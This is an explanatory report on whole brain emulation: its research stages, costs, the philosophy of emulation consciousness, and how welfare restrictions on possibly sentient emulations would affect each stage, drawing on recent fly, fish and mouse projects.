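# Which stages of brain emulation research would welfare restrictions delay, and by how much?

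## What are the stages of building a brain emulation, and why might welfare rules touch them?

Whole brain emulation is the attempt to copy a brain into software. Researchers would measure an animal's or a person's brain in fine detail, build a computer model with the same parts and connections, and run it. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) set out the early plan for the field in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) reviewed progress in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* and estimated that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on the goal. Some want to understand how circuits of neurons produce perception and memory. Others hope for a quick way to test psychiatric drugs, or for human-like AI.

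A good enough emulation might be able to suffer, so some philosophers have argued for welfare restrictions, which are rules or binding norms that limit research to protect a possibly sentient emulation. How long a restriction would delay research depends on which stage it applies to, and much of the work doesn't involve running a brain model.

Zanichelli and colleagues use "emulation" in a narrow sense taken from the 2008 plan. A simulation matches a brain's outputs by any means, while an emulation matches them by implementing the same internal causal dynamics, at some chosen level of detail, so that it behaves like the original for the same reasons. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. It may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but a diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. If asked about a childhood memory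 that the diary leaves out, the language model will most likely make up something plausible, whereas a true emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. Zanichelli and colleagues use "whole brain" to mean at least 90% of the neurons, and they treat faithfulness as a separate matter of degree, so a model can count as an emulation and still be a poor one.

### The pipeline

The first stage is recording neurons in a living animal. Researchers use implanted electrodes, which usually pick up no more than about a thousand cells at once, or a microscope, after engineering the neurons to make a protein that glows when they are active. These recordings show which cells are active together. To learn which cells drive which, researchers can switch chosen neurons on or off and watch how the rest respond. Modellers need these data to set the numbers in the model and later to check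 the result, and they have to hold some of the recordings back for the check to be fair.

Mapping the wiring requires a dead brain. Technicians fix the tissue chemically to preserve its structure, remove it, cut it into sections often tens of nanometres thick, and image each section with an electron microscope. Expansion microscopy, a newer alternative, uses a polymer to swell the tissue, by now up to twentyfold, until the connections are visible under an ordinary light microscope. It also keeps molecular labels, of which electron microscopy captures very few. Software then aligns the images and traces each neuron through the stack. People proofread the tracing because the software sometimes splits one neuron or merges two. Checking a fruit fly neuron takes 20 to 30 minutes and checking a mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more, according to *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), an essay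 by Schons, the project lead of the 2025 stocktaking. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which, and through which synapses.

Mapping destroys the brain, so researchers who want activity and wiring from the same individual must record the activity before slicing the brain. A team from Harvard, Janelia and Google Research recorded about 70,000 neurons in a larval zebrafish while it performed behavioural tasks, then scanned the same brain with an electron microscope. Such paired datasets are rare and expensive, and Schons regards them as the gold standard.

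By this stage the brain is dead, and the researchers have a very large file of data from it. To turn the file into a model, they write equations for each neuron, with adjustable values for such things as how fast the cell recovers after firing and how strong each synapse is. Even a fairly simple digital neuron has between 100 and 10,000 of these values. The connectome shows which neurons connect to which, but it leaves many of the values open, so modellers adjust those until the model's activity resembles the recorded activity. This step, called parameter fitting, already involves running the model, or pieces of it, to produce activity to compare with the recordings.

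The modellers then connect the fitted brain to a simulated or robotic body. Signals from the surroundings drive the model's sensory neurons, and its motor neurons move the body. Next, the team validates the model by testing it against recordings they held back and against the behaviour of real animals. When the model fails, they debug it, which means running it again to find out why. The fault may lie in the equations or in the data. If the map lacks some class of synapse, or the recordings never covered the right behaviour, the team has to go back to the laboratory for new measurements. Zanichelli and colleagues put great weight on this loop between modelling and measurement, because nobody yet knows which biological details an emulation needs, and they see no way to find out except by building models and checking them.

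In 2024, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, published a fruit fly model that shows roughly how far brain emulation has come. It used a map of the fly's wiring that other scientists had spent five years digitising. The Berkeley group fed simulated sugar signals into the model's taste neurons and let the activity spread through the connectome. The firing patterns matched those of real flies reasonably well, and the model reproduced aspects of feeding and grooming. Schons points out that the group silenced most of the virtual brain to get these results, and that the model could not fly, learn or court.

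### From worm to human

Researchers expect to emulate a series of animals with progressively larger brains before they attempt a person. The neuron counts below come from Schons, and the information on the state of the brain maps comes from Zanichelli and colleagues. The ratios are simple division.

| Organism | Neurons | Compared with the row above | Wiring mapped at synaptic resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
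| Worm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | | complete, in about ten individuals |
| Fruit fly (adult) | about 140,000 | roughly 470 times | complete brain, in both sexes |
| Mouse | about 70 million | 500 times | a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with proofreading unfinished |
| Human | about 86 billion | roughly 1,200 times | about a cubic millimetre of temporal cortex, almost all of it unproofread |

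The larval zebrafish, with well under a million neurons, is another early target. Several groups have imaged its whole brain, and reconstruction is under way. Schons thinks the field must show mastery of emulating brains with fewer than a million neurons, most likely in this fish, before a mouse or human emulation becomes realistic.

A large neuron count does not by itself bring a model closer to emulation, because the model may not copy any particular brain's circuitry. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China ran a model with 86 billion neurons, about as many as a human brain has, on 14,000 graphics processors at 1/120 of natural speed. They had no human connectome to work from, so they extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan and used far fewer synapses per neuron than a real brain has.

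### Why an emulation might matter morally

*Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) adopts the definition that a being has moral status if it or its interests matter to some degree for its own sake. For most people who worry about emulations, moral status depends on whether an emulation would feel anything. No instrument can determine this, and theories of consciousness imply different answers.

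Functionalists hold that consciousness depends on a system's causal organisation, whatever the system is made of. The best-known argument for applying this to emulations is in Chalmers's *Mind Uploading* (2014). Suppose surgeons replace your neurons one at a time with electronic parts that each respond exactly as the old neuron did. Your behaviour never changes, and you keep insisting that you are conscious. Your experience must then either vanish suddenly, fade gradually or stay. If it vanishes suddenly, a single neuron, or a fragment of one, makes the difference between a full mental life and none. If it fades, at some stages you have lost most of your experience but sincerely believe you have lost nothing. Chalmers finds both very hard to accept and concludes that consciousness stays even when the whole brain is electronic. He answers the objection that a simulated rainstorm is not wet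 by arguing that a simulated computer is still a computer, and that consciousness, like computing, depends on organisation. Bostrom and Shulman also think that a sufficiently accurate emulation of a human brain would be conscious, though they offer all their propositions tentatively.

The opposing view is that the rainstorm comparison is right. Under the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, consciousness is an intrinsic property of physical systems that have a certain kind of real causal power over their own states, and a program that describes such a system does not thereby gain that power. Tononi and Koch (2015), in *Consciousness*, compare such a program to a simulation of a giant star, which does not bend space-time around the computer. According to *The Problem with Phi*, a critique of the theory, its defenders accept that electronic hardware with brain-like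 connections and dynamics would be conscious, and deny this only of an emulation on a conventional digital computer. Seth (2025), in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, challenges the assumption that computation is enough and argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and More*, raises a more limited doubt. He grants for argument's sake that the mind is physical but asks whether the wiring diagram captures everything that matters. He notes that beliefs look like functional states but seeing green looks much less like one, and that if neurochemistry turns out to be part of experience, a copy of the wiring would leave it out.

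The two sides disagree about whether experience depends on the brain's pattern or its material. Experiments on emulations might not settle this, since both sides expect a perfect emulation to behave exactly like the original. The replacement argument concerns perfect copies, but the first emulations will have gaps and wrong values, and a functionalist may be unsure what, if anything, they feel. The moral status of animal emulations is also uncertain, according to Sandberg's *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), which proposes a principle of analogy for judging how people treat them. In a passage quoted in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg wrote that if it is cruel to pinch a mouse's tail, the same cruel impulse is at work in pinching the simulated tail of an emulated mouse.

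The case for welfare restrictions requires only a fair chance that functionalism is right. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine a company that emulates a human brain and gets it working by long trial and error. They think it is reasonable to give at least a 50% probability that the emulation is conscious and has moral interests, and unreasonable, on present evidence, to go below 1% for interests comparable to an ordinary person's. Even 1%, they argue, is a far higher risk of serious harm than we let airlines or drinks manufacturers impose on people. These figures are two philosophers' judgements about an adult human brain, and nobody should apply them to a worm with 300 neurons. But they show why someone who seriously doubts digital consciousness could still support some limits.

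### Laboratory animals and emulated ones

Brain emulation raises a second, separate welfare question about the animals that supply the data. Recording may involve surgery, implants and holding an animal's head still under a microscope, and mapping requires its death. At least for mice, the capacity to suffer is much less in doubt than it is for a program. These harms arise early in the pipeline, before any model exists. An emulation can be harmed only once a model runs, during fitting, embodied tests, debugging and validation, or in later use.

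A rule that protects laboratory mice could therefore slow recording without affecting computer models. Microscopy could likewise continue under a rule that stopped whole-brain runs to protect emulated mice. The two concerns may even conflict. If virtual animals replace real ones in medical research, as some advocates hope, delaying emulation would prolong experiments on live animals. But in a talk reported by Gizmodo, Sandberg said that virtual animals are no use for such experiments until the simulations are accurate, and that making them accurate will probably require tests on real animals. This report considers only the delays caused by restrictions that protect the emulation.

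### Critical path and slack

Stopping one stage for a year may delay the whole project by a year, by less, or not at all. Suppose a cook wants dinner ready at seven. The roast needs two hours in the oven and half an hour to rest, so it has to go in at half past four. The potatoes need one hour, so the cook can start them as late as six. If the oven fails for twenty minutes, dinner is twenty minutes late, but a phone call that keeps the cook from the potatoes from half past four until half past five doesn't delay dinner.

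The roast is on the critical path, the chain of dependent steps that sets the finishing time. The potatoes have ninety minutes of slack, which is how late they can run without delaying dinner. If the phone call had lasted two hours, the potatoes would have become the critical path and dinner would have been half an hour late. In general, a rule delays the finish only if it holds up a stage for longer than that stage's slack, and the delay is the difference between the two.

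In a hypothetical emulation project, recording and mapping an animal takes five years, and writing the software to run the model takes two, in parallel. A two-year ban on developing the software would not delay the project, because the software has three years of slack. A one-year ethics review that can begin only when the data and the software are both ready would delay the project by the full year, because every other task is already finished.

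An emulation team expects to go through several rounds of running the emulation, finding faults and measuring again. If each of four rounds needed its own one-year review, the project could finish four years late. The delay would be shorter if the reviewers got faster with practice, or if the team could use the waiting time to collect data it would need anyway.

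## Which stages can proceed without creating a mind that could suffer?

An emulation needs no protection until somebody runs it. Running a brain model means calculating how its neurons change from one moment to the next, so that each state of the model produces the next state. This doesn't happen in a preserved brain, a stack of images or a wiring diagram on a disk. Functionalists and defenders of integrated information theory can agree that a file feels nothing, the former because no causal organisation is operating in it and the latter because a disk drive lacks the causal powers of a brain. The question of whether a digital mind can feel therefore hardly arises before the modelling begins, though the earlier stages raise other moral questions, about laboratory animals and human donors.

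### Preserving the tissue

Technicians preserve a brain by filling it with aldehydes, which bind its proteins to one another and turn the tissue into a firm gel. A neuron fires by letting charged particles through protein channels in its membrane. Once the aldehydes have bound those proteins together, the cell can't fire again.

Storing a fixed brain for decades takes a further step. In 2015 Robert McIntyre and Gregory Fahy described aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, which adds antifreeze chemicals to the fixed brain so that it can be cooled far below zero without ice tearing the cells. McIntyre entered a pig brain for a prize for preserving the wiring of a whole large mammal's brain, and the Brain Preservation Foundation's *Aldehyde Stabilized Cryopreserved Pig Brain Evaluation Images* reproduces some of the electron microscopy. A 2024 review, *Structural brain preservation*, compared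 the available methods and concluded that only this one had demonstrably preserved a mammal's connectome, with a good argument that it would last at least a century.

The latest result comes from Nectome, a San Francisco company that released a preprint on pig brains in early 2026. *Congelan el cerebro de un cerdo sin dañar sus células*, from the Spanish broadcaster Antena 3, reports that the researchers began replacing the blood with fixative about a minute after the heart stopped, then added antifreeze and cooled the brain to about −32 °C. When they waited 14 minutes to start, the neurons and their connections stayed well defined, but after 18 minutes the damage was obvious. Future Timeline (2026) reported that the team could follow the neurons' fine branches in three dimensions in the good samples. Nectome hopes to preserve terminally ill people in this way, so it has a stake in the finding.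 The finding concerns only structure, and Guillermo García Ribas, a neurologist at the Ramón y Cajal hospital, told Antena 3 that even a partial recovery of function in a frozen human brain remains a long way off.

Human brains seldom reach the fixative within 14 minutes. *Organ donation and brain preservation after assisted dying* (2026) describes a woman autopsied 20 hours after her death. Pathologists could still make out synapses in a small sample, but the tissue around them was full of holes, which would probably make tracing harder. Storage can also lose information that a modeller might want. The preprint *Aldehyde-based cryopreservation of whole brains* notes that some molecules in brains kept in fluid gradually stop responding to the antibodies used to label them, and proposes storing whole fixed brains at sub-zero temperatures instead.

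### Turning tissue into images

Before imaging a brain with an electron microscope, technicians stain it with osmium tetroxide, a heavy-metal compound that makes cell membranes visible. This is routine for small blocks of tissue, but in a whole mouse brain the stain penetrates poorly, and the tissue changes volume and may crack. *A Scalable Staining Strategy for Whole-Brain Connectomics* describes a Harvard laboratory's 12-step procedure that stains an entire mouse brain without cracking it, which removes one practical obstacle to mapping a whole mouse brain.

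The microscopes then have to take a very large number of images. Davi Bock's laboratory took 21 million for the map of the female fruit fly's brain, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026). Bock plans to run smaller projects for biologists who have no access to the equipment, rather than produce another record-breaking connectome. According to the Brazilian magazine Superinteressante's *Cientistas revelam o mapa mais detalhado do cérebro de um mamífero*, more than 150 neuroscientists spent seven years mapping a single cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex. They cut it into 25,000 layers and found over 200,000 neurons and 523 million synapses.

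Expansion microscopy replaces the electron microscope with a cheaper light microscope. Ordinary light can't resolve anything smaller than about 200 nanometres, so the tissue has to swell twentyfold before a 10-nanometre feature becomes visible. Technicians can then identify types of cell by washing the tissue with fluorescent dyes that stick to particular proteins, such as the receptors for a given neurotransmitter. E11 Bio, a nonprofit research organisation, also uses protein labelling to make neurons easier to tell apart. It marks each cell with its own combination of proteins, a barcode that shows up as a distinct colour. If a branch disappears at the edge of one image, the software can look for the same colour in the next.

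All of this happens to dead tissue. The microscope records where a synapse was and perhaps which molecules it contained, but no step calculates what the synapse would have done next.

### Tracing and proofreading

Gerry Rubin, a senior author on the new male fly map, was a graduate student in 1971 at the Cambridge laboratory that mapped the first worm. He recalled in International Business Times Australia's *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain* that his colleagues had bought a giant computer to trace the neurons. After about two years they realised it wasn't nearly powerful enough, so they printed the images and traced them by hand with coloured markers.

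Software now does most of this. For the male fly, one AI model filled in the small gaps where the cut blocks of tissue met, and another traced each neuron through the volume. PATHFINDER, a tool from Google Research, deals with the mistakes that remain. Its developers trained a neural network on how real neurons branch and curve, using thousands of neurons that people had already checked. Before the software joins two fragments, the network scores how plausible the resulting neuron would be and rejects the join if the neuron looks implausible. Schons says PATHFINDER cuts human proofreading about 80-fold and can process 67,200 cubic microns of tissue an hour. At that rate a cubic millimetre takes nearly 15,000 hours, so a whole mouse brain would need a lot of parallel work.

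These programs are neural networks that do run at this stage, but they analyse images and do not simulate a brain. PATHFINDER assesses the shape of a neuron and has no information about how the neuron would behave. Any concern about the welfare of such a program would apply to image-recognition software in general, and would be no stronger because the images came from a mouse.

People still do a lot of the checking. The male fly's connectome, published in September 2026, has 166,700 neurons and took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to the MRC LMB's announcement, *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is about 32 minutes a neuron, close to Schons's figure for a fly. At 40 hours each, a mouse's 70 million neurons would take 1.4 million working years. An 80-fold saving would still leave 17,500, which helps to explain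 why E11 Bio wants to make the neurons distinguishable before tracing starts.

### What a mouse map would cost

The first worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron. Recent projects on small animals cost about $100 per neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues give that figure for larval zebrafish, and Schons gives it for animals such as fruit flies. Mapping a mammal's brain costs more per neuron because mammals' neurons are larger and branch more.

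In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, estimated the cost of mapping a whole mouse brain. Imaging would cost $200–300 million and require 20 electron microscopes running continuously for about five years. Human proofreading would add $7–21 billion, and the entire project could take up to 17 years. Schons now thinks expansion microscopy, barcodes and PATHFINDER could produce the same map in about five years for $100 million.

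That looks optimistic. If PATHFINDER cut Wellcome's proofreading costs 80-fold, about $90–260 million would remain. Adding Wellcome's imaging costs brings the total to roughly $290–560 million, so reaching the cheaper figure would also require large savings on imaging or a much bigger cut in proofreading. The proofreading cost is also uncertain, as Schons elsewhere puts it at about $1,000 per rodent neuron, or $70 billion for a mouse, which is at least three times Wellcome's figure. His essay also gives a more cautious estimate of low hundreds of millions of dollars for the first mouse connectome and tens of millions for later ones, but even that assumes that software takes over nearly all the checking. The low hundreds of millions seems the safer number. For a human brain, he simply multiplies by a thousand, which gives about $100 billion for the first.

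Nobody seems to have completed a connectome of a whole mouse brain yet. In September 2026 the MRC LMB described the male fly connectome as the largest of any whole brain so far and listed the mouse as a future target. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*, from the same month, describes the work on mice and fish as ongoing. The US National Institutes of Health launched a programme in 2023 that aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033. Money, labour and staining chemistry determine the pace of this work, and they don't depend on beliefs about digital minds.

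### Storage, chips and software

The main difficulty with a finished map is storing it. The cubic millimetre of mouse cortex takes up 1.6 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes), and Wellcome expected a whole mouse brain to take up about 500 petabytes. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (State of Brain Emulation Report), a short summary of the review by Zanichelli and colleagues, puts a human brain map at about a thousand times the size of a mouse's. That would be 500 exabytes, enough to fill half a billion one-terabyte drives.

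A running model needs far less storage than the images it is built from. Schons estimates that a fairly simple digital neuron needs 1 to 100 kilobytes of memory and one to ten million operations a second. A chip from the 1980s could have run about 2,000 of these neurons, and today's gaming hardware can run a model of a fly's brain. The table shows his requirements for the simplest kind of whole-brain model beside the size of the images. The image size for a human brain is Wellcome's mouse figure multiplied by a thousand.

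| | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Images for the wiring map | about 500 petabytes | about 500 exabytes |
| Memory to run a simple model | 1–2 terabytes | 1–3 petabytes |
| Calculations per second | 5–10 quadrillion | about 10 quintillion |
| Graphics processors | about 20 | about 20,000 |

The Allen Institute, a research nonprofit in Seattle, wrote in May 2026 that a human emulation would need something like an entire data centre. A mouse emulation would need much less. With 10,000 adjustable values per neuron, it would have about as many adjustable values in total as the leading AI models of late 2025.

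Large models are limited more by moving data than by raw processor speed. Processors spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other processors, which was the main reason the Fudan University model ran so slowly. Engineers can build larger memories and faster links between chips. Programmers can write simulators that divide a network across many machines, or that automatically work out how each value should change to bring the model closer to the recordings.

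None of this hardware is itself a brain model. Simulation software is a less clear case, because programmers have to run it to find bugs. They can do much of this testing with models of single cells, small circuits or randomly wired networks. A trial run at the scale of a whole brain should be considered separately, even if its only purpose is to test the machine.

### Animals and donors

These stages can still cause harm. The case for a separate welfare rule is strongest for recording, because the animal is alive. Electrodes damage the tissue they pass through. Optical recording often requires opening up the brain to reach the neurons inside, and a mouse that moves about during the experiment may have to carry a microscope on its head. To make the cubic-millimetre map, researchers recorded neurons in mice that were watching films and YouTube clips, and later cut up the recorded tissue. Switching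 neurons on and off could conceivably cause distress without any visible injury.

The number of animals used depends on how often the work fails. The team that both recorded and scanned a single larval zebrafish made hundreds of attempts before succeeding. The State of Brain Emulation Report suggests recording and scanning 5 to 20 insects to see how individuals differ, and predicts that ethical constraints will grow as the field moves towards mammals.

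These are reasons to use anaesthetic, to use fewer animals and sometimes to refuse an experiment. Laboratory-animal law already covers such matters in many places. But a recording session puts at risk a mind that already exists and does not create another. A rule that protects emulations would therefore not apply to it, just as it would not apply to surgery on a mouse in a cancer laboratory.

Human scans raise the problem of consent. *The Extremely Brilliant Brain* (2026) presents a scan of the complete brain of a 63-year-old man who had died of pancreatic cancer. He gave written consent before his death, and the researchers replaced his name with a code. The scan is too coarse to show synapses, so these precautions look sufficient. Consent is less clear for a synapse-level scan, because a person who agrees to anatomical research in the 2020s may not have agreed to somebody running a model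 of their brain in the 2050s, and nobody can ask them after they die. Replacing the donor's name with a code may also do little to protect their privacy if the wiring preserves some of their memories, as Nectome hopes it does.

A stored scan still falls short of a dormant person, because the wiring leaves many values open and researchers can't yet infer them from structure. Schons expects the first emulations to combine data from many individuals and to resemble nobody in particular. But a scan file lasts and people can copy it, so somebody might one day run it without permission, perhaps in a country with no rule against it. Any suffering would occur only once the file was run. Limits on who may hold a human scan, and consent forms that ask about emulation directly, would lower the risk without stopping the scanning.

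A rule meant only to protect emulations therefore need not stop preservation, imaging, tracing, storage, chip-making or recording, though animal law may restrict recording. Programmers could also keep writing simulators, and the rule would matter only when they loaded one with something like a whole brain. A legislator who doubted that limits on running emulations could be enforced might still want to restrict access to the brain maps as a precaution. There is some case for doing this with human scans, which hardly exist yet at the necessary detail. It is too late for flies, since anyone can already download the male fly's connectome for free.

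## When does running a brain model become a welfare question?

Simulating one neuron and running a finished mouse emulation for a month both count as running a brain model, but few people would worry about the first. A restriction that treated them alike would stop a lot of harmless work. The table orders the activities from least to most likely to create a subject, meaning something that has experiences.

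| Activity | What runs | Nearest example so far |
|---|---|---|
| Single neurons and circuits | One cell, or a patch of brain | 50,000 neurons of mouse visual cortex |
| Hardware tests | A large network with guessed wiring | Fudan University's 86 billion neurons |
| Parameter fitting | Many rough versions of a brain, or of part of one | A model of the fly's visual system |
| Whole-brain runs without a body | A real wiring map with artificial inputs | The Berkeley fly model |
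| Embodied runs | The same, with a simulated body and surroundings | Eon Systems' fly |
| Debugging | A nearly complete emulation that misbehaves | None yet |
| Long validation runs | A finished emulation, for days or longer | None yet |

Nobody can measure these likelihoods, so the order is a judgement. It depends on how much of a brain is running, how long it runs, and how closely it follows a real brain's causal organisation. The order also only compares stages for the same animal, since fitting a mouse model may well matter more than validating a worm model. The number of neurons alone is a poor guide. The patch of mouse cortex has over 150 times as many neurons as a worm, but it isn't connected to the parts of a mouse that make anything good or bad for the animal. The worm's 300 neurons are its entire nervous system.

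### What present models leave out

Zanichelli and colleagues grade brain models on seven dimensions, from pure simulation to emulation, and use the grades to define a "minimal brain emulation". At the emulation end of the scale, a model has a complete connectome with verified synapses and many types of cell. Its connections have plasticity, meaning that they strengthen, weaken, grow and disappear with use. It also includes several interacting systems of neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine that change how whole circuits respond. None of the existing models they rated scored highly on every dimension, and some features appeared in none of them. Schons's shorter list of essential features includes plasticity and hormones, and he also finds no model that has everything on his list.

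These gaps matter for welfare in different ways. A model without plasticity can't learn to dread anything, because events don't change its connections, but a moment of pain may not require memory. Neuromodulators strongly influence hunger, fear and mood, so it is harder to see what would make any state unpleasant for a model without them. If the connections are guesses, the main functionalist argument for consciousness doesn't apply, because it concerns copies that preserve the original's organisation.

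Zanichelli and colleagues designed their scale to distinguish emulations from simulations, and they don't address consciousness. A model could fall short of an emulation and still have some experience, or, if integrated information theory is right, meet every requirement and feel nothing. The features that today's models lack are a reason to think suffering is less likely in them, but don't rule it out.

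### A test with as many neurons as a human brain

To build the Fudan model, Lu, Du and colleagues scanned one author's brain with MRI, divided the scan into small blocks and gave each block neurons in proportion to its grey matter (*Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*, 2022). They used a second type of scan to estimate how likely any two blocks were to be connected, though it couldn't show in which direction the signals travelled. The wiring inside each block followed a general template in the cortex and was random elsewhere in the brain. Each neuron was a "leaky integrate-and-fire" neuron, which adds up its inputs, slowly leaks charge, and fires and resets when it reaches a threshold. The model left out the delays between neurons and the changes in connection strength that underlie learning.

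The results sound more alarming than the model's construction warrants. At rest, the model's simulated scan signal matched the real one with an average correlation of 0.93, but this is weak evidence of a deeper likeness because the group had adjusted the model to match that signal. The group also used the model's activity to predict how pleasant one volunteer, who was also an author, found a series of pictures. The predictions correlated with the volunteer's ratings at 0.575. This doesn't show that the model liked some pictures better than others, because it never received a picture. The group worked out from the volunteer's brain scan what signal to feed into the visual area, and a separate formula, trained on the volunteer's real brain activity, turned the model's activity into scores.

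A second of brain time took between 65 and 119 seconds to compute, depending on how often the neurons fired. Schons reports a run of about five minutes of brain time, which would take about ten hours at the slowest speed. For a functionalist, running slowly doesn't rule out experience, because signals can follow the same pattern at any speed. If the run contained any experience, it would have been about five minutes' worth, spread over up to about ten hours.

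The number of neurons and the continuous activity throughout the model are the best reasons for concern about the Fudan run. The guessed wiring and the lack of learning are stronger reasons against concern.

The group also checked the machine by placing a small, separate network inside the large one and running the same small network on an ordinary processor. They found that its neurons fired at the same times in both. Loading a real human connectome would make the welfare question serious, but engineers don't need one for this check because it works however the large network is wired.

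### Why fitting is already running

A ban on running emulations would also affect parameter fitting, which consists largely of running the model, although it sounds like construction.

The team starts with rough values for the model and runs it on the same sights or smells the recorded animal received. Software compares the result with the recording and calculates how to change the values. The team has to run the altered model to find out whether the change helped, and that run produces new errors to correct. They repeat this until the match stops improving.

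With 100 open values per neuron, the low end of Schons's range, a fly model has about 14 million of them. Changing them one at a time would take about 14 million runs for a single round of corrections. Modern software can instead work backwards through one run to calculate how each value contributed to the error, but each round still requires that run. If, for illustration, each run covers a ten-minute recording and the fit takes 5,000 rounds, the project would simulate about 35 days of brain activity before it had a version worth validating.

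The Fudan group fitted its model by running it, tuning the synapses while the simulated activity tracked the scan. It did this on a version with 200 million neurons and used the results to set the values in the full model. The group therefore didn't fit the full model directly, but the smaller version still had nearly three times as many neurons as a mouse.

The first versions in a fit have nearly arbitrary values and probably resemble a brain no more than Fudan's does. The last few hardly differ from the version the team goes on to validate. If that version is a subject, many of its discarded predecessors probably were too, and no obvious point in the process separates building the model from running it.

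So far, the best fitted models cover only parts of a brain. One, of the fly's visual motion pathway, has 64 cell types and tens of thousands of neurons. According to Troitsky Variant's *Муха на экране*, its makers took the wiring from the connectome and adjusted the missing values until the network could detect motion. The network then predicted the activity of real neurons that they hadn't used in the fitting. A visual pathway on its own raises little welfare concern, and teams may be able to fit other parts of a brain separately.

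### A fly brain without a body

The Berkeley fly model needed almost no fitting. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024), Shiu, Sterne and colleagues gave every neuron the same electrical properties and adjusted only one number, the effect of a single synapse.

They still ran the whole brain many times. In one experiment they activated the sugar-sensing neurons at eight different rates while silencing each of 200 other neurons in turn, for 1,600 combinations. In another they shuffled the connection strengths at random. With the true strengths, sugar always activated a motor neuron that helps extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube, but it did so in only one of 100 shuffled brains.

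The shuffling experiment is the best reason to take the model seriously, because it shows that the real animal's wiring produces the result. Tests in live flies also support the model. The team used light to activate 106 types of neuron. The model had predicted that 11 of them would make the fly extend its proboscis, and 10 did. Only four of the other 95 had any such effect. The model has evidently captured some of the fly's causal organisation.

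But very little of the model is active at once. Its neurons are silent until something drives them, so a weak sugar signal activated 45 of the 127,400 neurons and a strong one activated 455, less than half a per cent. Nobody had to switch the other neurons off, although Schons describes most of the virtual brain as silenced. Some neurons work by suppressing others, and activating one of these alone has no effect in the model because there is no activity to suppress. The team suspects that this caused one of its wrong predictions.

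Shiu and colleagues also activated the model's neurons for bitter tastes, which real flies avoid. This reduced the firing of the feeding motor neurons but had no lasting effect, because the model's connections can't change. Nothing in the model seems able to mind the taste. Restricting such runs would protect a few hundred briefly active simulated cells, and biologists would lose an easy way to choose which experiments to do on live flies.

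### Giving the fly a body

In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae and eats. Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly.

Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), makes much more modest claims. The company's engineers joined the Berkeley brain model to an existing model of a fly's body. Every 15 milliseconds, the software turns events such as contact with sugar or virtual dust into activity in sensory neurons, runs the brain model and reads the activity of a few descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body. A real fly has over 1,000 descending neurons. The engineers chose by hand how strongly each signal should affect the body, and they used controllers that could already make the body walk.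 The video also shows a lot of activity in the visual system, which the company calls "decorative" because it hardly affects what the simulated fly does.

*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, an essay on Eon's claim to have uploaded a fly, points out that the video would look much the same if a short script replaced the connectome and made the body groom when dusty, feed on sugar and otherwise walk. Eon also simulated none of the about 15,000 neurons in the fly's nerve cord that normally turn the brain's commands into leg movements.

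Bingni Brunton's group at the University of Washington took this further by building what it called a digital sphinx, which connected a worm's connectome to a fly's body through a small network trained to reproduce a fly's gait. The sphinx walked convincingly, even though a fly uses more motor neurons to control its legs than a worm has neurons in total. Brunton told The Transmitter that the training method can capture fly behaviour very well even when the model isn't biologically realistic.

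Lifelike movement is therefore very weak evidence of a mind, and it is limited evidence even in real flies. In an analysis reported by The Transmitter, sensory neurons had the most influence over muscles in their own part of the body, and one of the researchers said that local loops probably drive most actions.

A body could still matter because it lets the model's actions continually change what it senses next, and some people may think experience requires that. But Eon's fly has the same simplified brain as the Berkeley model, without hunger, learning or hormones, and a body adds little to the welfare risk until the brain model improves.

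### The fly that plays Doom

The release of the male fly's connectome, which includes the nerve cord, prompted many amateur experiments in September 2026. Within three days, a software engineer named Alex Wormuth had connected a simulation of it to the video game Doom, and the game runs around the clock. *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain* (Leong, 2026) describes how the program sends a pulse to two dopamine neurons as punishment whenever the fly's character takes damage. According to PlayGround.ru's *Муху-дрозофилу научили играть в DOOM*, the pulse changes the strength of nearly 4,200 connections in the mushroom body, the part of a fly's brain that forms learned associations.

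Wormuth then gave a simulated fly $100 to trade bitcoin. Qubit's *Hát persze, hogy már rá is csatlakoztatták egy muslica agyát a Doomra* (2026) reports that profits activate 15 reward neurons and losses activate two neurons that respond to unpleasant stimuli. After a day, the fly had gained $1. Another developer added a fear mechanism, according to Interia's *Cyfrowy klon muchy trafił do gier. Internauci tworzą szalone projekty*.

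The Doom fly has more features that could raise welfare concerns than Eon's does. It has some plasticity, runs for a long time, and sends its punishment signal to neurons involved in learning in real flies. But Wormuth says there is no evidence that it learns to survive longer, and an earlier version failed a test of conditioning. If the signal doesn't teach the fly to avoid anything, it is hard to call it a punishment. A version that learned to avoid damage, and applied what it learned in unfamiliar situations, would deserve more attention.

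In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Mineault (2026) examined the code behind several of these projects and found that most don't complete the loop from sensation to movement. The fly that plays Beat Saber, a rhythm game, was trained on a single track and makes little use of what it sees. In other projects, a trainable program on top of the connectome produces the behavior. Mineault says flatly that these virtual brains are not conscious.

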